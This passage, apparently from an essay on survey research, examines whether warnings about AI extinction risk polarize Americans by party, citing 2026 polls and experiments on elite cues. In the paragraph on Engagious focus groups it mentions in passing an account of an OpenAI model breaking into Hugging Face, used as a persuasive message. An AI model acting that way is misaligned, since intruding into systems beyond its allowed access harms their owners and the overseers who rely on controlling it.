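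An error in the first answer can also put someone in the wrong half. A worried person who carelessly typed 2% would count as unworried. Such mistakes make the two halves more alike and a real difference between them harder to see. A study that finds no significant polarization should therefore report the confidence interval for the difference, to show how much polarization is still possible.

### Party differences in the 2026 polls

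Researchers may find it tempting to use people's political party as a substitute for their initial views, because pollsters almost always ask about it. In a survey for Politico from September 13 to 15, 2026, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults about the risk of AI destroying humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the results by respondents' 2024 presidential vote.

| Answer | Right | Left | All adults |
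|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Moderate risk | 27% | 29% | 26% |
| At least a moderate risk | 61% | 72% | 63% |
| Pause AI development | 44% | 58% | 48% |
| Continue AI development | 40% | 28% | 31% |

The Blaze, a conservative outlet, emphasizes how closely the two sides agree about the danger. Similar shares of each side are almost certain of disaster, but the left is 11 points more likely to see at least a moderate risk. The gap on a pause is only slightly larger, at 14 points. If each side had about 700 respondents, each gap would have a margin of error of about 5 points, so the poll is weak evidence that the two sides disagree more about the remedy than about the danger. The progressive outlet Common Dreams, in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, quotes Politico's summary,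 which has the same overall totals.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked what American AI companies should do, 30% chose stopping development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. The Politico poll found much more support for a pause, probably in part because Quinnipiac's respondents could choose a slowdown instead. More people were worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%).

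Question wording greatly affects how much concern a survey reports. In 2026, 27% of voters in Jain's survey called extinction from AI likely, 63% of Politico's respondents saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and 73% of Quinnipiac's were concerned about it. Someone who put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% could truthfully have said that it was unlikely, that the risk was moderate and that they were concerned.

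Concern about the pace of AI also differs by party. In an AP-NORC poll (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026), 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans. Most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control.

These gaps may be fairly new. In a July 2023 YouGov survey described in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), three in four Democrats and the same share of Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten human existence. Clearer Thinking later found no statistically significant relationship between political alignment and overall concern about AI, although its measure covered 16 worries.

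### Why the polls cannot show what arguments do

The growing gap between liberals and conservatives could have arisen without attitude polarization, in which people react differently to the same argument. Liberals may have come across more warnings than conservatives. If a warning raises the concern of anyone who hears it by 10 points, and mostly liberals hear it, the gap will widen.

The groups' membership may also have changed. Someone already worried about AI might have started calling themselves liberal after coming to distrust technology companies. YouGov's figures can't rule this out because they compare liberals in 2023 with liberals now, rather than tracking the same individuals.

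People's concern may also depend on which party is in power. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which tracked American opinion with repeated surveys, found that Republicans became more supportive of AI development than Democrats starting in December 2024, just after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. The paper suggests that people are more comfortable with powerful new technologies when their own party controls the government. A Republican could become less worried for that reason without finding the extinction argument any less convincing.

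Surveys about AI and jobs have the same limitation. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes research on about 6,000 people in the United States and Canada whose beliefs about AI's economic effects varied with their party preferences. The researchers warn that politicians could exploit these divisions, but one round of questions can't show whether politicians created them.

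### Experiments with party and elite cues

A party or elite cue is information about where a party or a prominent person stands. In the COVID-19 experiments, cues polarized people in one case and backfired among supporters of both parties in others, so they could plausibly affect responses to extinction warnings in similar ways. No randomized experiment appears to have tested this, though several studies come close to doing so.

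In its July 2026 focus groups, Engagious tried warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the three names with an account of OpenAI's model breaking into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and reported a sizable persuasive effect. It also added an acknowledgment that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Because the sessions were different and the script changed in several ways, we can't tell how much dropping the names helped. Distrust of the messengers is one possible explanation for the July result, since 74% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

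Toscano and Stone removed the names from five quotations about AI and asked people whether they agreed with each one. Pope Leo XIV's call for moral discernment in building AI drew the most agreement, at 60%. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation drew the least, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. These results show how people respond to the words alone. Including the names for a random half of respondents would have shown how much the speaker mattered.

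A separate experiment randomly varied a hypothetical candidate's party and position on AI. Both Trump and Harris voters favored candidates who would make AI companies liable for harming children. However, the experiment measured people's willingness to vote for the candidate, not their concern about extinction.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) also randomized party labels, telling people about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates. One question was whether to stop developing, training and using powerful AI systems immediately. But the label identified who had misused AI, whereas a cue about extinction would identify who was worried about extinction.

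Accusing a messenger of bias can make their argument less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. A short message saying that the chatbot was biased against the participant's party made the conversation 28% less persuasive. Extinction warnings could lose some of their effect in the same way if people come to associate them with the other party.

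Another randomized study, registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, runs until November 1, 2026. It asks people to think about their economic identity or another identity, then divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different consequences of AI. This tests whether the identity they think about changes their priorities. The study does not attribute a warning to a political party.

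American politics now allows a direct test. In September 2026, the progressive senator Bernie Sanders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon headlined the same Washington forum calling for a stronger response to AI. Researchers could randomly assign Democrats and Republicans to read an extinction argument credited to Sanders, to Bannon or to nobody. Two more groups would learn only that Sanders or Bannon is worried about extinction, without reading any argument, and a final group would read nothing. If Republicans became more worried after reading the unsigned argument but less worried after reading the same text with Sanders's name on it, the name rather than the reasoning would be causing the backfire.
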